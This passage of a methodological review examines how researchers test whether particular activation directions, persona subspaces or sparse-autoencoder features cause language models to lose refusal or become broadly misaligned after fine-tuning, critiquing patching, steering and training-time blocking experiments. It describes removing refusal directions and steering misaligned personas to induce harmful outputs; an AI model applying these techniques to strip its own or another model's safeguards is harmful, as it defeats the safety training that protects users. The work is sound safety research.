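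The right amount to add can be much smaller than the amount usually added. Arditi and colleagues added the full average difference between activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Cao and colleagues studied models with weakened refusal, in which that difference at the template token had shrunk to about half its original size, so a comparable intervention would move activations about half as far. The intervention should also use each prompt's own value, because an average value is too large for some prompts and too small for others.

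The result of a swap may also depend on which model's refusal direction is used. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the base versions of three models to refuse, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning, or preference optimisation. In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other two methods. If later fine-tuning also rotates the direction, the component along the aligned model's direction can fall without any loss of signal, just as a frozen probe's reading can. Running the swap along the aligned model's direction, the fine-tuned model's direction, and the plane containing both would show whether the choice affects the result.

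### A route the model never used

Even a value taken from the other model can give a misleading result. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen with only two dimensions.

Suppose an activation is a pair of numbers (x, y). Later layers don't use x, and they add y to a refusal score, but y is normally zero. Fine-tuning changes the activation from (2, 0) to (−2, 0). This change can't affect refusal, so any damage fine-tuning did must lie elsewhere in the network.

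Now a researcher restores the component along v = (1, 1)/√2. It is √2 in the aligned model and −√2 in the fine-tuned one, so the patched activation is

(−2, 0) + (√2 + √2) · (1, 1)/√2 = (−2, 0) + (2, 2) = (0, 2)

The refusal score rises by 2, and the model may start refusing again.

| What the researcher restores | Patched activation | Change in refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| x alone | (2, 0) | 0 |
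| y alone | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (2, 0) | 0 |
| The component along v | (0, 2) | +2 |

The direction v combines a *disconnected* direction x, which differs between the two runs but has no effect, with a *dormant* direction y, which could have an effect but normally doesn't vary. The difference in x determines the size of the patch, and the patch changes behaviour through y. Neither model carries a refusal signal along this route.

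Makelov and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2's name task. They trained a direction inside one MLP block so that patching along it would make the model prefer the wrong name. They scored the patch by how much it reduced the logit difference between the two names, as a percentage of the original difference.

| Patched part | In the MLP block | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
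| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without the part that the next weight matrix ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation made the model slightly better at choosing the right name, but replacing one direction within it made the model considerably worse. Most of that harm disappeared after removing the part of the direction that the block's output matrix ignores. MLP blocks are especially prone to such misleading effects because their output matrices ignore so many directions. In this block, at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the output. The direction trained in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect in the same test.

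Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to the kind of weight edit ROME makes, so an edit can also work by activating a dormant pathway. This may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing had found little sign of them.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations nearly always vary along some directions that don't affect the next step, so a sound representation will usually include some of this variation.

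To show that the test can reject a good explanation, Wu and colleagues use a toy network from Makelov and colleagues. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. Since the second is always 0, only the third carries x to the output. Copying the third number from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output to 5. When Wu and colleagues remove the part of this direction that the output ignores and patch along the remainder, the output is only 1.8.

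However, their calculation leaves the remainder shorter than length one, while Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length one. When the remainder is rescaled to length one, the output is 5 again and the third number passes the test. The misleading direction in this network, an equal mix of the first two numbers, also passes, because with a single output, every direction that affects it has the same remainder after rescaling. The toy network therefore supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the test, but not for the reason they give.

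They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the model's answers. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a signal, so one that regularly closes half of a logit gap matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. That is reasonable for a circuit analysis, but if patching a direction almost never changes the model's behavior, the direction is a poor candidate for the cause of lost refusals, whichever route the patch uses.

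Much of this dispute is about terminology, but an explanation of fine-tuning must describe what happened in the two models as they ran, so it matters whether the patched state resembles one that either model enters. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls a patched activation *divergent* if it lies outside the natural range for the class it is meant to represent. Divergence is harmless when it doesn't affect later layers, and "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway, as (0, 2) does in the example. Strong steering carries the same risk because it can push activations well beyond anything a prompt produces.

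Telling the two kinds apart is hard because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows in advance which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason. One easy check is to compare restoring the direction with restoring the whole activation. If restoring the direction repairs refusal and restoring the whole activation does not, either the patch has activated a pathway the model doesn't normally use or the rest of the activation normally cancels the direction's effect. In both cases, the restored direction doesn't explain what fine-tuning changed at that layer. Researchers can also check whether the patched run's activations come to resemble the aligned model's in later layers.

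### Different vectors with the same effect

Steering results also can't single out one direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the approximate effect of a small push on the model's output scores:

change in logits ≈ αJv

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. If a vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ steer the model identically. In a real network, their effects only need to be close enough that nobody would notice the difference.

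This matters for mediation because researchers can draw conflicting conclusions about fine-tuning from vectors that have the same steering effect. In the two-dimensional example, steering along (0, 1) has the same effect as steering along (1, 1), because later layers don't use x. Fine-tuning moved the activation from (2, 0) to (−2, 0). A researcher who measured this shift along (1, 1) would report that fine-tuning suppressed the refusal direction, while one who measured it along (0, 1) would report no change.

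Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are less convincing than the algebra. They steered two models on five traits, such as politeness, and found that adding random perpendicular vectors to the steering vectors barely changed the trait scores (an average difference of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen). But the random vectors had length one, while the steering vectors were raw differences of means that could be much longer, so the additions may have been too small to matter. In another comparison, two methods of finding a sentiment direction in Llama gave vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions (a cosine similarity of −0.54) but produced similar scores, perhaps because neither vector had much effect.

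Two other studies found that different directions can have similar effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed, but steering with any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) derived seven vectors from different styles of prompt and found that their effects were highly correlated even when the vectors differed substantially.

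### Averages that hide reversals

An average steering effect can also hide prompts on which steering backfires. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found many datasets in which steering moved almost half of the inputs the wrong way. Some of the variation between inputs came from irrelevant features, such as whether the desired answer was labeled A or B. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tried several ways of writing the training prompts. All of them produced vectors that worked on average but moved 29% to 43% of samples in the wrong direction.

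These tests covered a wide range of behaviours, and refusal may be easier to steer than most. Still, a safety study should report how many prompts became more likely to be refused and how many became less likely. An average rise in refusal could come from a minority of prompts that respond strongly, and those may not be the prompts on which fine-tuning broke refusal.

### Controls for the push itself

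Any large disturbance might stop a model from refusing, so researchers need to compare their direction with random ones. The usual control is a random vector of the same length, but this isn't always fair, because activations can vary more along some directions than others. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the model's natural activations, their standard deviation along a unit vector v is √(vᵀΣv).

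Suppose the standard deviation of the activations is 5 along the refusal direction and 0.5 along a typical random direction. Adding a vector of length 5 then moves the activation by one standard deviation along the refusal direction but by ten along the random one. The random push could break the model simply because it moves the activation so far outside its usual range. Projection biases the comparison the other way. Projecting out the random direction removes only a tenth as much variation, so it will probably do nothing, and the refusal direction will look special merely because the activations vary more along it.

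A better control uses many random directions along which activations naturally vary as much as they do along the tested one, and pushes the activations equally far along each. Researchers can build these by mixing the directions along which activations vary most. For a claim about fine-tuning, it would also help to include directions along which fine-tuning moved the activations as far as it did along the tested one.

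Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, used similar matching for neurons to study why models refuse less often when they can call external tools. In all seven models where they made the comparison, disabling the neurons they had linked to one mode weakened the harm signal in that mode more than disabling random neurons did. The random neurons came from the same layers and contributed about as much to the signal overall. This rules out the objection that disabling any influential neurons would have done the same. However, they drew only one random set, so the comparison doesn't show how much the result would vary between sets.

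Researchers also need to check whether adding or removing a direction damages the model's other abilities. Arditi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction left scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning nearly unchanged. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, consistently fell, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Wollschläger and colleagues used directions that reduced this drop by 40% on average, so part of it came from the choice of direction rather than the loss of refusal.

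An intervention that restores refusal should also be checked for *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with Gemma-2-9B, the model gave harmful help on none of 420 test prompts after preference optimisation, compared with 7.9% after training with written reasoning. But the preference-optimised model also declined 31.6% of harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with 0.8% for the other. Similarly, adding enough of a refusal direction to a fine-tuned model may stop it from answering almost anything. If fine-tuning broke safety by changing the model along this direction, restoring the direction's original value should bring back refusals of harmful requests without making the model refuse more harmless ones than the aligned model did.

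### Features that drift

Recent studies often use the features of a *sparse autoencoder* instead of a single direction. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations by combining only a few directions at a time from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature, and researchers can often describe it by reading the texts that activate it.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used such a dictionary to study how chat training creates refusal. They trained the dictionary on the base version of Gemma-2-2B and then applied it to the chat version. They propose that chat training mostly changes when existing features activate and creates few new ones. To test this, they selected the 64 features in each model that responded most strongly to harmful instructions compared with harmless ones. Only 5 features were in both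 sets.

They then combined each set to approximate the chat model's refusal direction.

| Features selected in | Cosine similarity to refusal direction | Safe answers after removal | Refusals of harmless prompts after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Before any intervention, nearly all answers to the harmful prompts were safe. Removing the approximate direction built from the chat model's features was as effective as removing the refusal direction, although the similarity between the two directions was only 0.51. This is another sign that a strong effect doesn't identify one particular direction.

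Galichin and colleagues conclude that the drifting features mediate refusal. Their experiment shows that these features can be combined into a direction that controls refusal. But they fitted both combinations to the known refusal direction, and the combination of chat-model features fit more closely, so one would expect it to affect refusal more. To test mediation, one could set the 64 features in the chat model to their base-model values on the same prompts and check whether refusal disappears. The study also concerns how a model gains refusal, and losing it in later fine-tuning may involve other features.

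### Persona features and a 62% misalignment rate

In August 2026, Vetter and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and separate copies on good advice in the same fields. Comparing the two copies removes changes caused only by the subject matter. They ranked features by how much more active each was in the misaligned copy, then picked about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested either bad character traits, such as sarcasm or manipulation, or a loss of safe behaviour.

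About a fifth of these features caused misalignment when Vetter and colleagues added them to the original aligned models. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning.

Vetter and colleagues used a good control, drawing 50 features per model at random from the 200 that fine-tuning had strengthened most. In the three models for which they report the comparison, steering with these features produced an average of 0.06% to 0.20% misaligned answers at their best steering strength, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features. So a feature's content matters, and steering with an arbitrary feature that fine-tuning has strengthened doesn't generally cause misalignment.

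Vetter and colleagues got the 62% by trying a range of strengths and reporting the one that gave the most misaligned answers while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. It therefore doesn't estimate the pure indirect effect, which is how much misalignment fine-tuning causes through the feature. To estimate that, they would need to raise the feature only to the level it reaches in the fine-tuned model, which might produce 30% misalignment or almost none. The size of a feature's shift during fine-tuning also did not correlate with its steering effect, so a large shift is not evidence of a large contribution.

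Steering could also reverse the damage. In a Llama model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature linked to the assistant's role cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. Fine-tuning had weakened this feature, so strengthening it countered that change, but the researchers again chose the amount. The features that most effectively caused misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to repair it across all three fields. This would be surprising if fine-tuning caused misalignment mainly through those features.

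Vetter and colleagues then looked for the source of the features. They searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated each feature, and many were about villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on a feature's top 1,000 documents made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, but training on this human-written text did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model trained on text that had been lightly edited and converted into questions and answers, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent.

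New question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents worked better, with up to 10.4% of answers misaligned and under 10% incoherent. Pairs written from random documents produced 4.0% misaligned answers in the same model with the same settings, so the subject matter contributed, but so did the format or the machine-written style.

The failure of the human-written documents is a reason not to treat an active feature as a sufficient cause, but it doesn't rule out the persona explanation. Training on the raw documents often made the models write like web pages instead of answering questions, which could have hidden a change of character. The documents may also have strengthened the features less than harmful advice does. Researchers would separate these possibilities by making both kinds of training strengthen the features equally and comparing only models that still answer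 coherently.

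## What does blocking a change during training add?

Patching, steering and projection on a finished model test how it produces its behaviour now, but they don't show how training led to that behaviour. A fine-tuned model may misbehave through a particular direction even though training could easily have made it unsafe without that direction. It's also possible that a direction was necessary early in training but is hardly used by the finished model. To test whether an internal change is necessary, researchers can block it during fine-tuning and see whether the model still becomes unsafe.

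### Formation and expression

An internal change can carry the *formation* of unsafe behaviour during training, its *expression* once training is over, or both. Let B(s,e) be the rate of unsafe answers, where s = 1 if a block is active during training and e = 1 if it is active when the model answers test questions. Then

formation effect = B(0,0) − B(1,0)

expression effect = B(0,0) − B(0,1)

Training might first lower its loss by moving activations along one direction, then spread the new behaviour over many others. In that case, blocking the direction from the start might prevent the behaviour, while removing it at the end would change little. Conversely, a finished model may depend entirely on one direction, but if training produces the behaviour another way whenever that direction is blocked, the formation effect is zero. This substitution is why freezing the layers where patching restored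 refusal did not reliably preserve refusal.

The formation effect is a difference between two training procedures, so it isn't one of the indirect effects defined earlier. Projection also holds a component at zero for every prompt, which may not be its value in the aligned model. A closer counterpart to those indirect effects would run the aligned model on the same text at every training step and copy the component's value into the model being trained. With LoRA this needs no second set of weights, because switching off the learned correction recovers the aligned model.

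### A persona subspace found before fine-tuning

In July 2026, Nadaf tested formation and expression on the same internal structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using risky financial advice as the main training data.

Nadaf looked for the structure before any fine-tuning. The aligned model wrote a neutral answer to a question, then read it twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as careful. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations reflected what the model had been told about the writer. Nadaf repeated this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and kept the four main directions of difference in each field. These subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. About 82% of their shared core lay outside a similar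 core for writing style.

The interventions used a version of this subspace with up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Without it | With a random subspace or vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project the subspace out throughout training | 0.0% | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Project it out after training | 17.7% | 27.9% | 28.2% |
| Project it out of the weight gradient | 26.6% | 26.7% | – |
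| Add its main direction to the untouched model | up to 45.4% | 0% | 0% |

In the first experiment, the projection acted on every token and stopped training signals from flowing back through the removed directions. Nadaf switched it off before testing, so the 0.0% measures what the weights had learned. The rate stayed at 0.0% when the training data was sports advice, and when Nadaf first removed the subspace's overlap with the direction for the model's usual assistant character. After a second pass through the data, it was 0.02%, compared with 25.3% without the projection.

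Projecting out the subspace after training removed only 36.0% of the misalignment (95% interval 16.6% to 51.9%). Nadaf suggests that a trained model may also express misalignment through other routes, or that projection may simply be a weaker operation on a finished model. Other routes are plausible, because OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features whose activity falls in misaligned models, and strengthening some of them brought those models back towards alignment. Removing a persona would not restore the activity of these features.

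### Is the subspace necessary and sufficient?

Nadaf calls the subspace necessary and sufficient for broad misalignment, but the case for necessity has a serious gap because the projection also removed the behaviour the training data taught. The share of answers to financial questions that followed the reckless training fell from 0.902 to 0.000, although Nadaf had required it to change by no more than 5 percentage points.

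This measure depends on the same alignment score as the main outcome, so anything that makes answers look more aligned lowers it. Its collapse is therefore not independent evidence of damage. The model may also have learned nothing from the bad advice, which would produce the same scores of 0.0% and 0.000. With the projection, the average alignment score was about 93 out of 100, close to the untouched model's 95 under a harmless random push.

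The alternative explanation would require a drastic loss of learning. Misalignment had already reached 30.0% a quarter of the way through ordinary training, so merely slowing training wouldn't explain a rate of zero at the end.

Alternatively, the model may have learned to give reckless advice but stopped giving it when Nadaf switched the projection off. During training, later layers never received the blocked component. At test time the component came back, perhaps with the cautious value it has in the aligned model, and could have suppressed what the other weights had learned. Nadaf's experiments cover three of the four combinations of training and testing with and without the projection, but not B(1,1), in which the projection stays on for both. If the model gave reckless advice in that condition, the subspace would matter for expressing the behaviour but not for learning it.

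The random control is weaker than the match between 27.5% and 27.7% suggests. The random subspace has the same size and layers as the persona subspace but may carry much less of the activations' variation, like random directions in tests on finished models. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, a random direction would typically capture about 1% of an activation's length. In a preliminary check, at least one persona direction captured 5% or more. Projecting out the random subspace may therefore have removed almost nothing, and Nadaf acknowledges that the study did not include a control matched for use. Nadaf also drew only one random subspace, so the three training runs show how much results vary between runs but not between random subspaces.

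The result for sufficiency depends on the dose, meaning the size of the added vector, which Nadaf measured as a share of the typical length of an activation. The untouched model gave 0.3% misaligned answers at a dose of 15%, 19.8% at 25%, and 45.4% at 30%. As with Vetter and colleagues' persona features, the relevant dose is the one that fine-tuning produces. If that were 15%, the pure indirect effect would be close to zero, and if it were 30%, the effect would be larger than all the misalignment that fine-tuning caused. The two experiments also manipulated slightly different mediators, because the added vector was only the main direction of the subspace, while the projection removed all of its directions.

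A direction can be sufficient to cause misalignment without being how fine-tuning causes it. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, built a direction by prompting an aligned 32-billion-parameter model to be evil or ethical. Adding it to that model made 11.5% of answers misaligned, while a random direction produced none. But when they removed it from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, at the layers they had selected for the test, misalignment rose from 21.0% to 27.3%. Removing a direction derived from the fine-tuned model's own misaligned answers lowered the rate to 10.1%.

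All of Nadaf's results come from one model and one fine-tuning method. They are strong evidence that this subspace matters to what the model learns from bad advice, but they don't yet show whether it matters specifically for becoming broadly misaligned or for learning the advice at all.

### Steering away can make things worse

Drake and Eberstadt also intervened during training. Projecting out a persona direction reduced misalignment when they fine-tuned on insecure code, but subtracting a persona direction from the activations increased it when they fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They switched off both interventions before testing. The table gives averages over three training runs.

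| Training | Intervention | Without it | With it | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, LoRA, 32B | Projection | 5.1% | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| Medical advice, all weights, 32B | Subtraction | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |
| Medical advice, all weights, 7B | Subtraction | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% across runs |

The increase is easier to understand with an example that tracks only the component of the activation along the persona direction. Suppose this component is 1 in the aligned model, training can adjust it freely, and the model fits the bad advice best when later layers receive a value of 5.

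| Operation during training | Later layers receive | Left when the operation ends |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Subtract 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Add 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Project out | 0 | 1 |

If a researcher subtracts 4 at every step, the weights learn to supply 9 so that later layers still receive 5, and the 9 remains when the subtraction stops. If the researcher adds 4 instead, later layers receive 5 without any change to the weights. With projection, changing the component can't affect the loss, so training doesn't push it away from 1.

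*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) adds a trait's direction to prevent the trait, which Drake and Eberstadt describe as the mirror image of their result. The invented example suggests why both can occur, although real training may compensate only partly or fit the data another way.

Drake and Eberstadt take the increase as evidence that the persona direction mediates misalignment from medical advice. It shows that training responds to interference with this direction in a way that makes the model less safe, an effect that interfering with random directions did not have. But it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning uses the direction. Suppose the model fits some harmless dataset best when the component stays at 1. Subtracting 4 during training would still change the weights to produce 5, and the model could become misaligned once the subtraction stopped. Steering away from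 the direction during fine-tuning on good medical advice would test this. If misalignment appeared there too, the intervention would be creating much of the misalignment.

They also steered towards the persona while training all the weights on insecure code. Misalignment was 0.50% with or without steering, so they conclude that pushing a model along the direction during training isn't enough to make it misaligned. In the example above, however, adding the direction makes the weights learn less of it, so one wouldn't expect misalignment after the steering stops. The result is weak evidence about what would happen if the weights themselves had learned to supply more of the component.

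### The data or the operation?

Drake and Eberstadt attribute their opposite results to the training data. Insecure code has little to do with a bad character, so a model with limited room to change uses the persona as a shortcut. If the shortcut is blocked, the model learns the coding task separately. Bad medical advice is closer to general misbehaviour, so the persona becomes part of the solution and is hard to remove during training.

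Some independent support for this comes from measurements of how strongly the training loss depended on the persona direction in each of four models trained on different data.

| Training data | Dependence of the loss | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports advice | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

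The order matches perfectly, but with four datasets that would happen by chance once in 24 times.

The steering experiments don't isolate the effect of the data, because the intervention changed along with the data. Drake and Eberstadt used projection for code and subtraction for medical advice. Nadaf argues that this difference explains the reversal. The financial-advice experiment supports that view, since projection prevented misalignment there even though the advice was openly bad. Nadaf also cites Drake and Eberstadt's finding that projection lowered misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8% in a model trained on medical advice. But they applied that projection after training, so the result concerns how misalignment is expressed, and can't show how projection during training would affect whether it forms.

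The fine-tuning method also differed. Projection worked during LoRA training, while subtraction backfired when training could change every weight. Projecting out the persona while training all the weights on bad medical advice would show whether using subtraction instead of projection explains the reversal. Subtracting the persona during LoRA training would also help.

### Penalties and ways around them

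Projection makes a component unavailable to later layers. Other methods add a penalty to the training loss, so the model can still use the component, but doing so raises the loss. Training may then produce the same behaviour in another way that gives a lower loss.

When Chen and colleagues penalised changes along a trait's direction, the model came to represent the trait along other directions, according to Nadaf. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) chooses its targets more carefully. It takes features that shifted during harmful fine-tuning and tests each one in both the aligned and the misaligned model. A good candidate increases misalignment when pushed in the direction of its shift in the aligned model, and reduces misalignment when pushed the opposite way in the misaligned model. Training then penalises the selected features. This worked at first, but misalignment returned during a second pass through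 the data, which the paper attributes to other features or layers taking over.

As with frozen layers, if misalignment returns despite a block, the original features may still have mattered in ordinary training. A successful block is evidence only for the length of training tested. Nadaf's projection held through a second pass, even though the layers after the last blocked one could have rebuilt the component.

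*RefusalGuard* applies a penalty to refusal. It leaves the model's weights frozen and learns small edits δ to the activations instead. If P projects onto the aligned model's refusal subspace, the penalty is the average of

‖Pδ‖²

over the edited layers and positions. Edits outside the subspace cost nothing. In tests on Llama and Gemma models, this lowered attack success more than the other defences did, relative to ordinary LoRA, and kept performance on the intended tasks competitive.

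This is good evidence that the defence works, but weaker evidence about why ordinary fine-tuning breaks refusal. LoRA changes weights and *RefusalGuard* changes activations, so comparing them mixes the effect of the method with that of the penalty. Training the same edits once without the penalty and once with an equally strong penalty on other well-used subspaces would isolate the role of the refusal directions. The penalty also applies to edits on the training data. If that data contains only harmless requests, the penalty doesn't directly limit what the learned edits do on harmful requests. Later layers can also turn an edit outside the refusal subspace into a change inside it.

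### Blocking directions in the weights

A block can also act on the weights. Nadaf's gradient experiment prevented training from changing two kinds of weight matrix in ways that would make them write directly along the persona subspace. Misalignment was 26.6%, almost the same as without the restriction, and the model still learned most of the narrow behaviour (0.819, compared with 0.801 unrestricted).

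This doesn't contradict the result for activations. Suppose an update in layer 10 writes along a permitted direction a, and the unchanged weights of layer 12 turn a into the persona direction p. Later layers then receive p even though the update never writes along it. Projecting p out of the activations blocks this route, but projecting it out of the update doesn't. Nadaf found something similar when editing a finished model to remove the persona subspace from the weights that write to the residual stream. After the edit, the same small push still produced misalignment, and about 97% of the newly measured persona subspace lay inside the one the edit was meant to clear.

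Springer and colleagues give another reason why protecting weight directions may fail. They define the loss of a safety skill as the drop in the log-probability of ideal responses. Near the aligned model, a weight change Δθ causes a loss of about

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F measures how sensitive those responses are to each direction in weight space. If only a few directions matter, an unrelated update should hardly touch them. For a random update to 8 billion weights, 1,000 sensitive directions would receive on average one part in 8 million of its squared length.

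Real training doesn't take one random step, though. Consider a network with two weights, a and b, both starting at zero. The new task has the loss

L = −a − kab

and safety is sensitive only to b, with a loss of ½λb². At the start, the gradient of L has no component along b. But as training increases a, the term kab begins to reward increases in b. After a short training time t, a is about t and b about kt²/2, so the safety loss is about λk²t⁴/8. This is the fourth-power growth in Springer and colleagues' theory, and a check of the first gradient would have missed it.

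That alone doesn't defeat a projection that researchers repeat at every step, because setting every update to b to zero keeps b at zero. The projection fails if the sensitive direction turns as the weights change. Suppose the safety loss is instead

½λ(b + ca²)²

At the starting point, the safety loss still looks sensitive only to b. With b blocked, training moves a to t, and the safety loss grows to ½λc²t⁴ even though b never changes. A defence would have to recalculate the sensitive directions during training.

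The theory shows how a fixed block can fail but doesn't establish how often this happens. It assumes that the aligned model already gives exactly the ideal distribution of responses, and that the task's curvature pushes the weights into sensitive directions. Selecting the training data doesn't guarantee safety either. Guo and colleagues found that conflict between a few benign examples and safety training can cause a collapse but isn't necessary for one.

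A more direct way to test whether movement along certain directions in weight space breaks safety would be to undo that movement in a normally fine-tuned model and check whether safety returns.

### Specific prevention or less learning?

Blocking a change can make a model look safer just by disrupting training, because the model then learns less of everything, including misbehaviour. In Drake and Eberstadt's 32-billion-parameter model, subtracting a random direction lowered misalignment from 19.2% to 12.0% on average, and in one run from 17.3% to 7.8%. Without a comparison, someone could easily have reported that run as successful prevention.

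Measuring the trained skill separately from safety helps to rule this out. In their insecure-code experiment, Drake and Eberstadt could check the code itself instead of reusing the alignment score. When they projected out the persona during training, 8.0% of the model's coherent code was insecure, compared with 10.4% when they projected out a random direction. The model therefore kept most of the narrow behaviour while its broad misalignment fell by about three quarters. This is better evidence of a specific effect than Nadaf's, even though misalignment fell by less.

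Their random control has the same weakness as Nadaf's, because it matches the persona direction in length but not in how much activations vary along it.

Blocking can remove the intended skill even when it targets directions that look relevant. Nadaf recounts an experiment by Casademunt and colleagues (2025), who also projected out directions during fine-tuning. When they removed the largest directions of change without first checking what those directions represented, misalignment disappeared, but so did performance on the intended task.

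A useful baseline would be a model trained without the block and stopped once it has learned the trained skill as well as the blocked model has. If the two models are equally misaligned, the block has only reduced learning. If the blocked model is safer, the persona or refusal direction probably has a more specific role. Matching the models on training loss instead is less precise, because a model can lower its loss by copying the style of the answers without learning their content.

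Researchers who block a persona also need to check whether the model can still portray a bad character when asked. In a separate experiment, Nadaf prevented training from changing weight directions that three misaligned models had in common. This reduced a measure of the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for blocking random directions. But it also cut a measure of the model's ability to portray a competent bad author from 9.31 to 3.50, while the score with the random block was 9.56. Blocking a persona may therefore prevent misalignment partly by damaging the model's ability to represent characters.

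Costa and Vicente (2026) test that ability in more detail in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They had models answer questionnaires while playing 100 different people, and measured how extreme and how consistent the answers were. Fine-tuning on insecure code already disturbed this role-playing. It raised the share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the scale from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after training on secure code. Running the same test on a model trained with a persona block would show whether it can still play varied characters, or whether the block prevented misalignment by making all its characters alike.

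## How much hidden bias would overturn the conclusion?

A *sensitivity analysis* calculates how badly an assumption must fail before a conclusion changes. When researchers observe a mediator across many fine-tuned models, the weakest assumption is usually that nothing unmeasured affects both the mediator and the outcome. Statisticians have several ways to calculate how strong such a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Hidden causes are no longer the main concern when researchers patch or steer a model instead, but researchers then need to check whether the result holds under other reasonable ways of running the experiment.

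### A hidden cause in the linear model

Imai and colleagues start from Baron and Kenny's regressions, with T for the treatment:

Y = α₁ + β₁T + ε₁

M = α₂ + β₂T + ε₂

Y = α₃ + β₃T + γM + ε₃

The correlation between the errors ε₂ and ε₃ is ρ, which is zero under sequential ignorability. If a hidden cause affects both, ρ is generally not zero, and the indirect effect is

β₂(σ₁/σ₂)[ρ̃ − ρ√((1 − ρ̃²)/(1 − ρ²))]

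ε₁ and ε₂ have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ̃. Researchers can estimate everything in the formula except ρ. The indirect effect is zero only when ρ equals ρ̃, so ρ̃ is the tipping point.

In an invented example, a laboratory fine-tunes many copies of one aligned model, randomly assigning each copy to mathematics problems (T = 0) or general instructions (T = 1). The mediator is the harm readout of a frozen probe. Training on instructions rather than mathematics lowers the readout by one unit, so β₂ = −1. Among models trained on the same data, the standard deviation is 1 for the readout and 0.20 for harmful compliance, so σ₁/σ₂ = 0.2. Among these models, those with a lower readout comply more (ρ̃ = −0.6).

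| ρ | Indirect effect |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.170 |
| 0 | 0.120 |
| −0.3 | 0.070 |
| −0.6 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −0.093 |

Ordinary regression assumes that ρ is zero and attributes 12 percentage points of harmful compliance to the faded readout. If ρ is −0.3, the figure is 7 points, and if ρ is −0.6, it is zero. More data of the same kind would not show which value of ρ is correct. Imai and colleagues prove that, in this model, the data are compatible with every ρ between −1 and 1, and therefore with an indirect effect of any size.

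### Is a correlation of −0.6 plausible?

Researchers have to judge ρ from what they know about possible hidden causes. For a single hidden cause,

ρ² = R²_M × R²_Y

where R²_M and R²_Y are the shares of the remaining variation in the mediator and the outcome that the hidden cause explains. Reaching ρ = −0.6 takes a product of 0.36, for instance 60% of the variation in both, or 40% in one and 90% in the other. Zhang and Ding (2022) summarise robustness in a similar way for Baron and Kenny's method, as the smallest share of variation that a hidden cause must be able to explain to overturn the result.

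A known cause can serve as a benchmark for hidden bias. Suppose the laboratory didn't record learning rates, and similar experiments elsewhere show that the learning rate explains 50% of the remaining variation in the readout and 40% of that in compliance. If a higher learning rate lowers one and raises the other, ρ is −√0.2, or about −0.45, and the indirect effect remains positive but falls by two thirds, from 12 points to 4.

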